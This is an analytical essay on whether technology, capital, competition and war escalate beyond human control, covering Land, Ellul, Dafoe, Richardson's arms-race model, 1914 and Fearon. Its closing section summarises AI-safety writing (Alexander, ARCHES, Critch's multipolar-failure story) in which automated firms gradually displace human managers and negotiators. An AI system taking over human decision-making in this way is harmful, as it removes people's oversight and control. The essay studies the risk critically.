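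*Exocapitalism*, a later book by Poliks and Trillo, offers a similar theory in which capital needs markets but not workers. e-flux reports that the book treats capital as "an algorithmic germ" that could live as easily in silicon or a colony of bacteria as in people, and traces its gains to arbitrage, buying where a thing is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Arbitrage requires price differences, and so requires markets, which Krašovec thinks capital might abandon. The two theories therefore conflict over whether capital would still need markets once it no longer needed people.

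### The brakes that Land leaves out

Tuomas takes Land seriously as a guide to automation and cryptocurrency but finds that he neglects the half of cybernetics concerned with stabilizing feedback. Deleuze and Guattari held that capitalism also restores what it dissolves, a process they called "reterritorialization". Vincent Lê raises the same objection with Land in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. Tuomas's present-day examples are the return of hard borders alongside global trade, and campaigns for the traditional family alongside looser cultural norms. Land tends to class such things as resistance to capital. If capitalism itself produces them, though, they are part of the process, and nothing guarantees that acceleration will prevail.

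Tuomas points to another contradiction in Land, who presents capital as alien to human understanding yet is confident about where it is going. If capital really exceeded our understanding, it might speed up, stall or change direction, and we would have no reason to expect one of these over the others. Tuomas adds that capital still circulates through human labour, so a strike can interrupt it.

Tuomas's main objection is that ecological catastrophe, which acceleration itself is bringing on, is more likely to arrive than the technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours. Even Bitcoin, which Land admires for its abstraction, uses large amounts of electricity. The climate is a harder limit for the theory than a shortage of wood or coal. In Krašovec's history of energy, industry moves on to a new fuel before the old one runs out, but this doesn't answer the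 objection, because the damage comes from finding and burning the fuel. Still, nobody knows when either the catastrophe or the singularity would arrive. Tuomas was also writing in early 2022, when he could say that the idea of a singularity had faded, and progress in AI since then has weakened that part of his argument.

### What could prove Land wrong?

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani started from ideas close to Land's and later turned against them. His *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), published by Triple Ampersand, is a deliberately impolite attack that makes two different charges.

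One objection to Land is that he mistakes winning for being right. Land argued that if everything we want leads through Pythia, an imagined machine intelligence, then Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that oxygen is what he really wants. He similarly argues that prices record what happened under particular laws, shortages and inequalities of power, and can't show that the result was good. This seems correct, but it weakens Land's case for welcoming capital's escape more than his prediction that it will happen. Someone could accept the objection and still expect capital to escape, with more reason to dread it.

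The other charge is that the view allows no argument to count against it. Negarestani writes that Land treats an objection as a symptom, a bit of friction in the process, and so diagnoses whoever raises it instead of answering them. Butler's letter used the same trick on anyone who said that people could not destroy their machines.

Land's own texts bear this out. He can attribute slower growth to "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions". In *Crypto-Current*, he holds that capital has no serious way to die that isn't also an innovation within it. When Srnicek and Williams proposed in 2013 to keep technological acceleration and drop capitalism, Land replied that anything able to feed acceleration consistently must be capital "by essence". The Dangerous Maybe, in *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, likewise reads Land's equation of capitalism with AI as intended to be true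 by definition.

Evidence can neither refute nor support a statement that is true by definition. By 2025 the asset manager BlackRock ran one of the largest Bitcoin funds in the world. 421 counts this as a victory for Land over his former colleague Mark Fisher, who thought capitalism could only recycle its past. Yet Bitcoin's inventor had promised money with "no trusted third party", and a company that holds coins for its clients is a trusted third party. One reader can see Bitcoin taking over Wall Street and another can see Wall Street bringing Bitcoin under its control, and Land's theory gives no way to decide between them.

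Calling a setback a delay can be a testable claim rather than an evasion. Astronomers expected Halley's comet back in about 1758. Before it appeared, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it by 618 days, and he predicted that it would pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759. It did so on 13 March. Clairaut had identified the causes of the delay, calculated their effect and committed himself to a date, so he could have been badly wrong.

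Land once did something similar. Tuomas recalls his 1990s prophecy that nothing human would be left in the near future, which came with a list of dates running from 1500 to 2011. From 1980 onwards, each gap between dates is half the one before: sixteen years, eight, four, two, one. If the gaps kept halving, the dates would converge on 2012. That year passed, and Land kept the thesis. Lê has defended him elsewhere by saying that "only time will tell", a phrase Negarestani attacks as a way of avoiding argument. Time can settle a forecast only if someone has specified what should happen and by when.

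Land's account still implies some testable claims. If the time for decision is shrinking, laws should increasingly arrive after the thing they address has changed. If humanity is a temporary host, firms and states should come to need less of people's work, money and consent. And if people are not in control, no large society should be able to hold back a profitable technology for decades without falling behind. A society that managed it would count against him, even if he called the result a delay, because being able to delay a technology for as long as people like is a form of control.

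## Technology and competition: why no one can hold back

In 1954 Jacques Ellul argued that no society could hold a technology back, and he did so without a theory of capital. *The Technological Society* is about what he called *la technique*, all the methods that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency. It includes machines, but also bookkeeping, propaganda and the training of athletes.

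Ellul argued that the most efficient method selects itself. Once people can measure what two methods yield, they have nothing left to decide, just as they don't decide whether four is greater than three. He also argued that each technique creates a need for others, and gave an example from the cloth trade. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work so fast that spinners could not supply enough yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny made up the shortage. Soon there was more yarn than weavers could use, which gave Edmund Cartwright a reason to build a power loom. Ellul concluded that technical progress is irreversible and that it speeds up, since people can combine each new method with all the existing ones.

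Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. For example, a city might build an incinerator to get rid of its rubbish and use the heat to warm ten thousand homes. When residents start to recycle, the furnace runs short of fuel, and the city buys rubbish from elsewhere to keep it running. Winner thought that people drift in this way, by small and reasonable steps, into arrangements they never chose as a whole.

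Both descriptions fit a good deal of modern life, but neither explains why a society that dislikes where it is heading doesn't stop. Ellul's comparison of three with four settles the choice only for people who want more of what is being counted. Many Amish farmers still plough with horses, though they know a tractor is faster. A body of methods can't put pressure on people, as Ellul thought *la technique* did. The city could shut its incinerator and pay for other heating. Something else has to put those who refuse a technology at a serious disadvantage.

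### Competition as the missing force

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, later director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed that this force is competition between societies, a thesis he called military–economic adaptationism. Opponents of technological determinism had argued that a technology merely opens a door. Dafoe repeated his reply in 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation: "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

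The spread of farming shows how this could work. Dafoe notes evidence that the typical person became less healthy after people took up farming, so it is hard to explain the change as something people wanted. When farming was new, most bands of foragers could ignore it. But grain fields feed more people than the same area of forest, so farming villages grew, needed more land and had more men to fight for it. Neighbouring foragers then had to take up farming too or lose their land to farmers.

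Most societies adapt before they are defeated. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation, who pointed out that engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to crash an aeroplane to learn that the wing is bad. Governments similarly see a stronger neighbour and reform before it attacks. This makes the thesis harder to test. If a minister buys new artillery for fear of a war that never comes, and leaves papers full of national pride but no record of a defeat, a historian could reasonably conclude that pride was the reason for the purchase.

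Dafoe limits the thesis to whole societies over long periods. Wars are rare in the life of any one town or workshop, but over several centuries nearly every society has faced one. Scholars who study a single invention closely therefore see people arguing and choosing, while those who compare whole civilisations find that these adopted much the same technologies. He thinks each group may be right about what it studies. Competition may explain why nearly all states ended up with railways and rifles, but it doesn't explain the shape of a particular locomotive or what one country did in one decade.

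He compares the determinist to someone who noticed, before anyone understood gravity, that the tide is high when the Moon is overhead. The pattern was real even though nobody could explain how the Moon moved the water. The comparison is a little generous to the determinist, because people can predict tides to within minutes but can't predict history with anything like that precision.

One of Dafoe's examples shows how much room the thesis leaves for choice. Drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, he says that Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its politics, until the Second World War, when they had become too costly and the country adopted a national grid. In fact, the change began in peacetime. In 1926 Parliament created the board that built the grid. Even so, Britain kept the system it preferred for decades before cost forced it to change.

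Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Gunsmiths went on making matchlocks in small numbers, so Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan lost the technology, but the country did fall about two centuries behind. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and showed what his cannon could do. He gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return in a year with more ships. Within fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and the new one sent people abroad to learn every industrial skill they could. Japan had been free to hold back only as long as no stronger power chose to interfere.

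Qing China also faced Western navies. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Japan succeeded in modernising its state while China failed. The contrast limits what Dafoe's thesis can explain, because both countries suffered for falling behind but only Japan caught up quickly. This may not be a problem for his thesis over a long enough period, since a society that fails to adapt loses ground to one that does. But it means that competition can harm states that refuse to adapt and still not force them to change.

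It is also unclear how strong this pressure still is. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and doesn't base its housing policy on fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but said that warnings about a rival's lead still influence domestic politics.

### A game with two rivals

A simple game shows how two societies might both adopt something that leaves both worse off. Suppose two rival states can each automate their armies or hold back, with these results:

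| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A automates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. So A gains one point by automating, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both automate and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state has made a mistake, because holding back alone would have left it with 1 instead of 2.

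If any state that automates is certain to lose 1.5 points, perhaps through trade sanctions, both states hold back. Against a rival that holds back, state A gets 2.5 points by automating and 3 by holding back. Against a rival that automates, it gets 0.5 by automating and 1 by holding back. Any certain penalty above 1 point has the same effect. Neither state can control the build-up in this game alone, but the two can stop it together if they can agree on a penalty and enforce it.

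Enforcement depends on detecting breaches. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed twice the gain from a breach, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed ten times the gain. Submarines are easier to count than changes in the software that runs them, so a treaty that works for submarines could fail for their software.

Rivals can also punish each other if they expect to keep meeting. Suppose each holds back until it sees the other automate, then automates for good. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 every round. Cheating leaves it worse off if the chance of each further round is above one half. But if the cheating stays hidden for three rounds, the state gets 4 three times, and the chance of each further round has to be above 79% to deter it.

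All of this assumes that a state gets 4 by automating alone. If its new weapons are unreliable, it might get only 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both states held back. Each state would then automate only if it expected its rival to, so the two would need reassurance about each other's plans more than penalties for automating.

States could therefore act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma when they are not. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives reasons to think that the US military overrates new weapons. It points to errors such as underestimating how long projects take, to rivalry between the services, and to programme managers who misrepresent their projects to get money. Dotson (2015) discusses how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable, and how that belief affects politics. Where the new weapons are unreliable,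 the belief could be enough to get them built, since a state convinced that its rival will automate does best to automate too.

Cost also matters because it affects how many parties have to hold back. Dafoe observes that some of the ideas behind neural networks came long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and that once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment. If only three governments could build a weapon, and each independently had a 99% chance of abstaining, the chance that all three would abstain is 97%. With a hundred equally reliable groups, it falls to 37%.

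### Does rivalry make states adopt technology faster?

The game shows that competition could force societies to adopt technology they don't want. Two large statistical studies provide evidence on whether this has happened in history.

In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Milner and Solstad tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They asked why many countries adopt many technologies at once in some periods. They argue that governments often protect the interests that a new technology would harm, but are less willing to do so when they feel threatened from abroad.

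One study measured competition between states over two centuries by how concentrated power was. For each year, it took every state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use, and calculated how unequal the shares were. In the study's model, a government is more willing to support new technology when its possible opponents are close to it in strength, because a few more railways might change the outcome of a dispute with an equal but won't change one with a far stronger or far weaker state.

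When power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average, the expected growth in a technology's use per head rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, enough to cut the time it takes for use to double from more than sixteen years to less than thirteen. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign challenge, the relationship became about 20% stronger, as one would expect if fear of other states explained it.

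They illustrate the mechanism with Sweden. For more than a quarter of a century, the Swedish parliament rejected proposals to fund railways, and private attempts to build them failed. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and it dominated the parliamentary session that began in late November. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon decided to pay for them. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue. The Swedes had put off the decision until a war more than a thousand miles away changed their minds. Yet by Ellul's reasoning they had no choice to make, because railways cut freight rates by more than half.

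The statistics can look more precise than they are. They use more than 80,000 observations, but the concentration of power has only one value a year for the whole world, and neighbouring years are much alike. Milner and Solstad still found the relationship when they repeated the test with one observation for each of 188 years, and they ran further checks for trends that merely coincide. Even so, two centuries contain only a few large shifts in the balance of power, and many other things changed at the same time.

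They found that, at an average concentration of power, the use of these technologies was already growing by more than 4% a year, and that a more competitive world raised that rate by about a third. They also argue that governments often held technologies back when they felt safe, which may matter more for the claim that no one can hold back.

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, examined a much longer period, almost 10,000 years up to the Industrial Revolution. They recorded, century by century, which of 46 military technologies, such as kinds of armour and fortification, were present in each of 373 societies across 35 regions. They then tested which conditions in one century predicted the level of military technology in the next. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia, and the spread of iron and cavalry all predicted it. Productive farming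 did too, though less reliably. The size of a society and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference once the other conditions were taken into account.

This last result fits Dafoe's point about scale. If a large, well-run empire had no advantage over a small kingdom with the same access to trade routes, iron and horses, then military technology depended mostly on things no single ruler controlled.

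But Turchin and colleagues did not measure competition. The Silk Routes carried ideas as well as armies. Iron and cavalry made neighbouring societies more dangerous, but craftsmen could also use them as a basis for further inventions. And a larger world population may have contained more inventors. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer and others, technology grows at the rate kNT, where N is world population, T is the existing stock of technology and k is a constant. If the population doubles, technology grows twice as fast, even without rivalry. Turchin and colleagues' findings are compatible with this model, with Dafoe's thesis or with a mixture of the two.

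The records also don't always distinguish a society that copied its neighbour's weapons from one that its neighbour conquered. Dafoe's thesis predicts that one or the other will happen but not which, so neither outcome would refute it. The records do show some societies losing military technologies for a time, which is hard to reconcile with Ellul's view that technical progress never reverses.

### Too few armies

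Selection reliably favors the better method only when there are many contests. Suppose the better of two methods wins 60% of contests. If 500 pairs of firms compete, the better method wins about 300 times, and the chance that it wins fewer than half is a few in a million. But if two armies fight a single war, the worse method has a 40% chance of winning.

Bendor and Shapiro (2018), in *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries*, argue that chance matters more in international politics than in other fields because there are too few militaries for luck to average out, and each is so tightly integrated that a small accident can affect the whole organisation. In September 1862, for example, Union soldiers in Maryland found a copy of Robert E. Lee's orders wrapped around some cigars, a discovery that had nothing to do with which side had the better weapons or methods.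 The Union commander learned from the orders that Lee had divided his army, and Lee's invasion of the North ended within a week.

This objection weakens the part of Dafoe's mechanism that works through defeat more than the part that works through imitation, because a general staff can copy a weapon without first losing a war to it. But imitation depends on states judging correctly what works, and when luck has decided a war, they may copy the winner's mistakes along with its strengths.

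*Myths of military revolution* argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded overseas by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. Hernán Cortés, for instance, took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and many thousands of local allies. For this period, the paper rejects the usual account of European conquest as military selection on a world scale. In that account, constant war among European states gave them better guns, new tactics and stronger governments, which they used to defeat everyone else. But these innovations were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas.

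*Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* gives guns a larger role. By the 1700s Europeans dominated gunpowder technology, although it had come from China and armies throughout Eurasia had used it expertly. Competition alone can't explain this lead. The paper attributes it to a tournament in which rulers compete through war and learn by doing, so that those who use guns most also improve them most. Whether a ruler kept investing in guns depended on his political incentives and on whom he had to fight. A ruler who mainly fought mounted nomads, for example, had less use for heavy cannon than one who besieged his neighbours' towns.

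These two accounts disagree about how much the guns mattered, but neither describes rivalry pushing every society along the same path. *Myths of military revolution* stops at the Industrial Revolution, so it doesn't cover Dafoe's Japanese case, which depended on steamships. If its account of the earlier centuries is right, a society could fall behind Europe in weapons and still survive for a long time, and the pressure Dafoe describes was much weaker then than in the age of steam.

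## War that feeds on itself: escalation and arms races

Dafoe's argument is about whole societies over centuries. A similar pressure can build within a single war or a few years of rivalry, and people described it long before machines took part in military decisions. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought against Napoleon, gave the classic account in the 1820s.

### Clausewitz's wrestlers

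Clausewitz, in *On War*, compares war to a wrestling match in which each man tries to throw the other and leave him unable to resist. He finds no natural limit to how hard each side has to try.

A side that uses force without restraint has an advantage over one that holds back, so the milder side must become equally ruthless or lose. Neither can safely aim for less than the other's complete defeat, because an enemy who can still fight may win. Each also has to outdo the other's effort, so if one state expects to face 50,000 men and raises 60,000, its enemy has reason to raise 70,000. Clausewitz called each of these three pressures a "reciprocal action" and thought that in pure logic each leads to an extreme.

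Clausewitz spent most of the chapter explaining why real wars fall short of the extreme. They would reach it only if they broke out with no history behind them, consisted of a single blow and settled everything for good. Real governments know something about their opponents. They can't use all their strength on the first day, since a country's fortresses, rivers and allies can't all be brought into action at once. And the losers often regard their defeat as temporary. So each side holds something back, and Clausewitz noticed that this gives the other a reason to do less, just as greater effort by one side prompts greater effort by the other.

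The political aim also limits the effort, since a government that wants one province will sacrifice less than one fighting for its existence. Clausewitz thought real wars last long enough for a guiding intelligence to change their course, so he rejected the view that war, once begun, displaces policy and follows its own laws. He thought the greatest wars look the least political because their political aim is itself to destroy the enemy. A war that seems beyond a government's control may therefore be serving that government's aim.

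Clausewitz was puzzled that armies spend so much of a war doing nothing, because if one side gains by waiting, the other should attack at once. He explained this mainly by arguing that defence is stronger than attack, so a side that would prefer to fight now may still be too weak to take the offensive. Commanders also know little about the enemy and tend to overestimate its strength. The delays give them time to correct mistakes, and Clausewitz thought that without pauses the fighting would again escalate towards the extreme. His confidence that policy can control war thus depends partly on war being slow, and machine-speed decisions could weaken his argument.

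He also dismissed the idea that governments might one day settle wars without masses of soldiers, by comparing their strength in "a kind of algebraic action". About a century later, a pacifist applied algebra to war.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist best known for his work on weather forecasting, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains that the equations captured a common view of how that war had come about. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war.

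For two hostile states, A and B, the equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is A's level of arms and y is B's, while dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which these levels change. k measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and l how strongly B reacts to A's. The constants a and b, which Richardson called "fatigue", measure how much the expense of a state's existing arms slows further arming. The constants g and h are grievances, which would lead each state to arm even if the other had no weapons.

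Suppose that neither state has any arms at the start, the fatigue coefficients a and b are both 1, and the grievance terms g and h are both 10. If the reaction coefficients k and l are both 0.5, each state's arms level off at 20 units, where the rival's arms add 10 units a year, grievance adds another 10 and fatigue removes 20. If k and l are both 1.2, the reaction to the rival exceeds fatigue at every level above zero, and each state's stock of arms, x, grows by 0.2x + 10 units a year.

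| Years | Arms of each state, k = l = 0.5 | Arms of each state, k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 86 |
| 10 | 20 | 319 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,680 |

As arms accumulate, the constant 10 matters less and less, and in the end the total doubles about every 3.5 years.

In general, the race settles if ab is greater than kl and runs away if kl is greater than ab. Because the rule multiplies the two reactions, a weak reaction by one state can offset a strong one by the other. If A keeps its reaction at 1.2 but B lowers its own to 0.5, the race settles with 55 units for A and 37.5 for B. So B can stop the race without A's agreement, but it ends up with fewer arms than A, which may be the outcome it fears.

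An arms race is less likely to stabilize when it involves more rivals. Smith notes that a race among three countries can be unstable even when each pair of them would be stable. If each state has a fatigue of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each rival, two states settle at 25 units each. If a third joins, each state faces two rivals and its combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, so the race runs away as before.

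The same feedback can also drive disarmament. If both reactions stay at 1.2 but goodwill replaces the grievances, so that g and h are −10, two states with more than 50 units each will arm without limit, while two with fewer than 50 each will disarm until they have nothing left. A strong reaction therefore magnifies whichever movement is already under way, as Clausewitz had observed of effort and restraint.

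Governments also take time to notice a rival's weapons, approve the money and build their own. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds this delay to a version of Richardson's arms race model and shows mathematically that a stable balance can break down when the delay passes a critical length. Arms levels then swing up and down, because each state responds to what its rival had some time ago.

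Richardson himself wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The runaway case therefore shows what happens if nobody intervenes, and can't show that nobody will. In 1951 he published a note in the journal *Nature* under the title *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*

### Do real states behave this way?

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the model allows, and he took this as support. But he acknowledged that other wars had begun without an arms race.

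The growth in arms spending before 1914 is weaker evidence of an arms race than it seems. Spending would also have grown exponentially if generals and arms makers in each country had persuaded their own government to spend 10% more every year, regardless of what the other side did. Smith points out that the same growth could have occurred if both alliances had been responding to some third power.

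Later researchers therefore tested directly whether each state's spending responds to its rival's. They had to make many choices, such as which exchange rate to use and whether to count money or warheads. Smith warns that researchers can keep trying combinations of these choices until one confirms what they already believed. A state's budget in one year also predicts the next year's so well that it leaves little for the rival's budget to explain.

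India and Pakistan provided some of the better evidence for the model. Their military spending looked like a stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Economists have also studied Greece and Turkey many times, with conflicting results. *A time-integrated Richardson model* (2001) proposes solving the measurement problem by adding up military spending over time, and reports that the resulting variables can be estimated reliably from historical data. Nearly two decades later, Smith still found only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's kind.

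An arms race can reinforce itself without following stable equations, since states may react strongly in one decade and weakly in the next. But if their reactions change when a government falls or a new weapon arrives, the reaction coefficients k and l summarize people's decisions, so they can't be evidence that people had no choice.

### Living off the war

Some people gain from a war and have reason to prolong it. During the Thirty Years War, the general Albrecht von Wallenstein raised an army for the Holy Roman Emperor and supported it largely by taking money and food from the districts it occupied. A bigger army could occupy more districts and also needed more of them to support it. In the 1990s, rebels in Sierra Leone sold diamonds from the land they held to buy weapons that helped them keep it.

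In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon notes that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens. He calls this problem very important in practice, although he leaves it out of his own theory. This split between leaders and citizens can explain why a war continues when most of the people in it would be better off with peace.

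Such a war reinforces itself but is far from self-sufficient. Wallenstein's soldiers ate what peasants had grown, and a district they had stripped bare could not feed them again. Identifiable people also keep such a war going for their own ends, so it does not direct itself. Yet removing them may not end the war. The emperor dismissed Wallenstein in 1630, later recalled him, and approved the plot that killed him in 1634, but the war lasted another fourteen years.

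### The railways of July 1914

The First World War is the best-known case of a war that supposedly started itself. Taylor (1969), in *War by Timetable*, wrote that it was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Under the Schlieffen Plan, it would send most of its army west and defeat France before Russia, which mobilised more slowly, was ready. If Russia prepared while Germany waited, Germany would lose this head start and its chance of a quick victory in the west, so even preparations that Russia meant as a precaution gave the German generals a reason to act.

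Military thinking before the First World War made waiting look more dangerous than it was. F. N. Maude's introduction to a pre-war English edition of *On War* cites Clausewitz's principles to argue that a state must bring every man, horse and gun to the decisive field as quickly as possible. Maude adopted Clausewitz's idea that war tends toward extremes but left out much of what Clausewitz thought restrained it. Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win short, decisive wars, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence. Clausewitz had thought that a strong defence allows armies to wait, but leaders who believed the attacker had the advantage could not see that waiting was an option.

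*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) is a debate about whether military plans overwhelmed the politicians. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that they did. On 24 and 25 July, the Russian government decided on far-reaching preparations for mobilisation and tried to keep them secret, which suggests to Trachtenberg that it knew how Germany might respond. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought Russia was bluffing until he learned on 29 July that it had ordered a partial mobilisation. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution to its quarrel with Serbia. Later that day, Russia ordered general mobilisation, which left no time for negotiation.

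Trachtenberg accepts that general mobilisation cut short talks that might have succeeded. But he argues that the leaders had become interested in talking only because earlier military measures had convinced them that war was close. Those measures also left too little time for diplomacy. He thinks the crisis could easily have ended without war if the Russians had mobilised more slowly or the British had offered mediation sooner.

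Politicians also overrode military convenience when they wanted to. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes how the French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash would make France look like the aggressor. Paul Ham writes in *War by train timetable* that the trains were difficult, though not technically impossible, to stop once they had left. On 1 August, the Kaiser asked Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the army east instead of west. Moltke told him this was impossible, but after the war the general who had run the army's railway section wrote a book to show that it could have been done.

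Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, goes further, arguing that Germany preferred a continental war in 1914 to facing a stronger Russia later. If he is right, there was no runaway process to blame on the timetables. Copeland and Trachtenberg disagree about who took which risks and why, but both describe governments making choices that affected the outcome.

Barbara Tuchman popularised the timetable view in *The Guns of August* (1962), where "the pull of military schedules" drags reluctant leaders into war. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls her interpretation mistaken but of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis later that year. President Kennedy had read the book and was determined not to repeat the story it told, which helped him to stop and think.

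### Why not settle beforehand?

Fearon argues that both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree in advance on the outcome the war would have produced. Any explanation of a war therefore has to show what prevented such a deal, a question that escalation theories tend to skip.

He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each ($50 on average, minus the $20 cost), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A's chance of winning is p, and the costs to A and B as shares of the prize are c and d, both do better than fighting under any division that gives A a share between p − c and p + d.

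The two sides can't reach a deal if both are too optimistic. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects $60 from war and won't settle for less, but there is only $100 to divide. In this example, no deal is possible once each puts its chance above 70%. They could compare what they know about their armies, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply believe the other. Fighting can supply the missing information. If the first battles lower both estimates to 60%, each expects only $40 from fighting on, and a settlement is possible again. Wars can thus start and end by choice, even though both sides are guessing at their chances of winning.

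A deal can also fail because nobody can enforce it. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 50% now to 95% next year. Next year A would rather fight than accept less than $75, so B can't count on keeping more than $25. B does better to fight now for an expected $30, provided that winning now settles the matter for good. A would promise to leave B $40, but B can't enforce the promise. German fears about Russian rearmament, due to be complete in 1917, fit this pattern closely. Powell (2006) argues that such commitment problems can help explain wars that missing information alone explains poorly.

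By Fearon's argument, the usual story of the arms spiral, in which one state arms out of fear and its rival, now more frightened, attacks, is incomplete. It doesn't explain why the first state didn't offer a deal if it foresaw the attack, or what prevented the rival from giving a believable warning if it didn't. In a separate paper on arming, Fearon objects that states in Richardson's model react automatically and never decide how much to arm or whether to attack. Smith compares military arms races with those that biologists describe between foxes and rabbits, in which each species evolves in response to the other. Unlike foxes and rabbits, governments can negotiate, even if they often do so badly.

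Fearon assumes that each state acts as one rational person, which leaves out profiteers and overconfident generals. He therefore shows how leaders could choose war rationally, but not that they always do. Leaders can also choose war without controlling the outcome. When a rival will be stronger next year, both governments would prefer a reliable promise to a war, but neither can make one. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is close to random, so even a war that leaders chose may have been impossible to predict.

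Only one of the four claims, self-reinforcement, holds up against this evidence, and only for some rivalries at some times. Before automation, wars and arms races always needed soldiers, people to feed them, and taxpayers. The trend towards larger forces was sometimes unintended, but it was not steady, because governments changed how strongly they reacted. The last days of July 1914 are the best evidence that war can get beyond control, but they don't show that leaders who wanted to stop were unable to. On 6 August, after the war had begun, Poincaré thought "the worst thing that could happen" was for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation.

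## AI researchers: societies that stop needing people

Firms, governments and armies have always needed people. Since about 2016, some AI researchers and writers have asked what would happen if these institutions no longer did. Their argument assumes that AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human work and judgement, and that organisations that use it outcompete those that don't. It doesn't depend on hostile machines or a theory of capital.

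### From a battery maker to a production web

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an early version of this argument in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He described it as "inspired by" Land, though he wasn't sure he had understood Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time because doing so is more profitable. An automated fund buys the shares. In the end, the company sells batteries only for lorries that carry materials between other automated companies, and output keeps growing although nobody benefits.

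Alexander anticipated an objection that critics later made to Krašovec, that somebody has to buy the goods. He answered that a company that turns steel into mining robots and a company that uses mining robots to produce steel could keep each other in business forever. But he doubted that anyone would finance such a loop on purpose. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sell to people, and so on, so he thought a closed loop would have to form by accident. His example of an accident was a pair of pricing programs that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. This shows that programs can react to each other in ways nobody intended, but a price that no one pays can't sustain an economy. Alexander didn't expect an ascended economy, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive first.

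In *ARCHES* (2020), a research agenda on AI and human survival, Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed the economic displacement of people among the conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely. They urged researchers to study the side effects of many AI systems interacting, because systems that are harmless individually may do damage together, just as careful drivers can cause a traffic jam.

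Critch turned this into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, competing technology companies sell software that helps managers run a business. A firm that buys it then takes a series of steps that each make commercial sense.

| What the firm does | Why it pays | What people stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the software recommend decisions, then manage the staff | Profits rise, and firms that refuse fall behind | Managing |
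| Trades mainly with other automated firms | They reply faster and close more deals | Negotiating |
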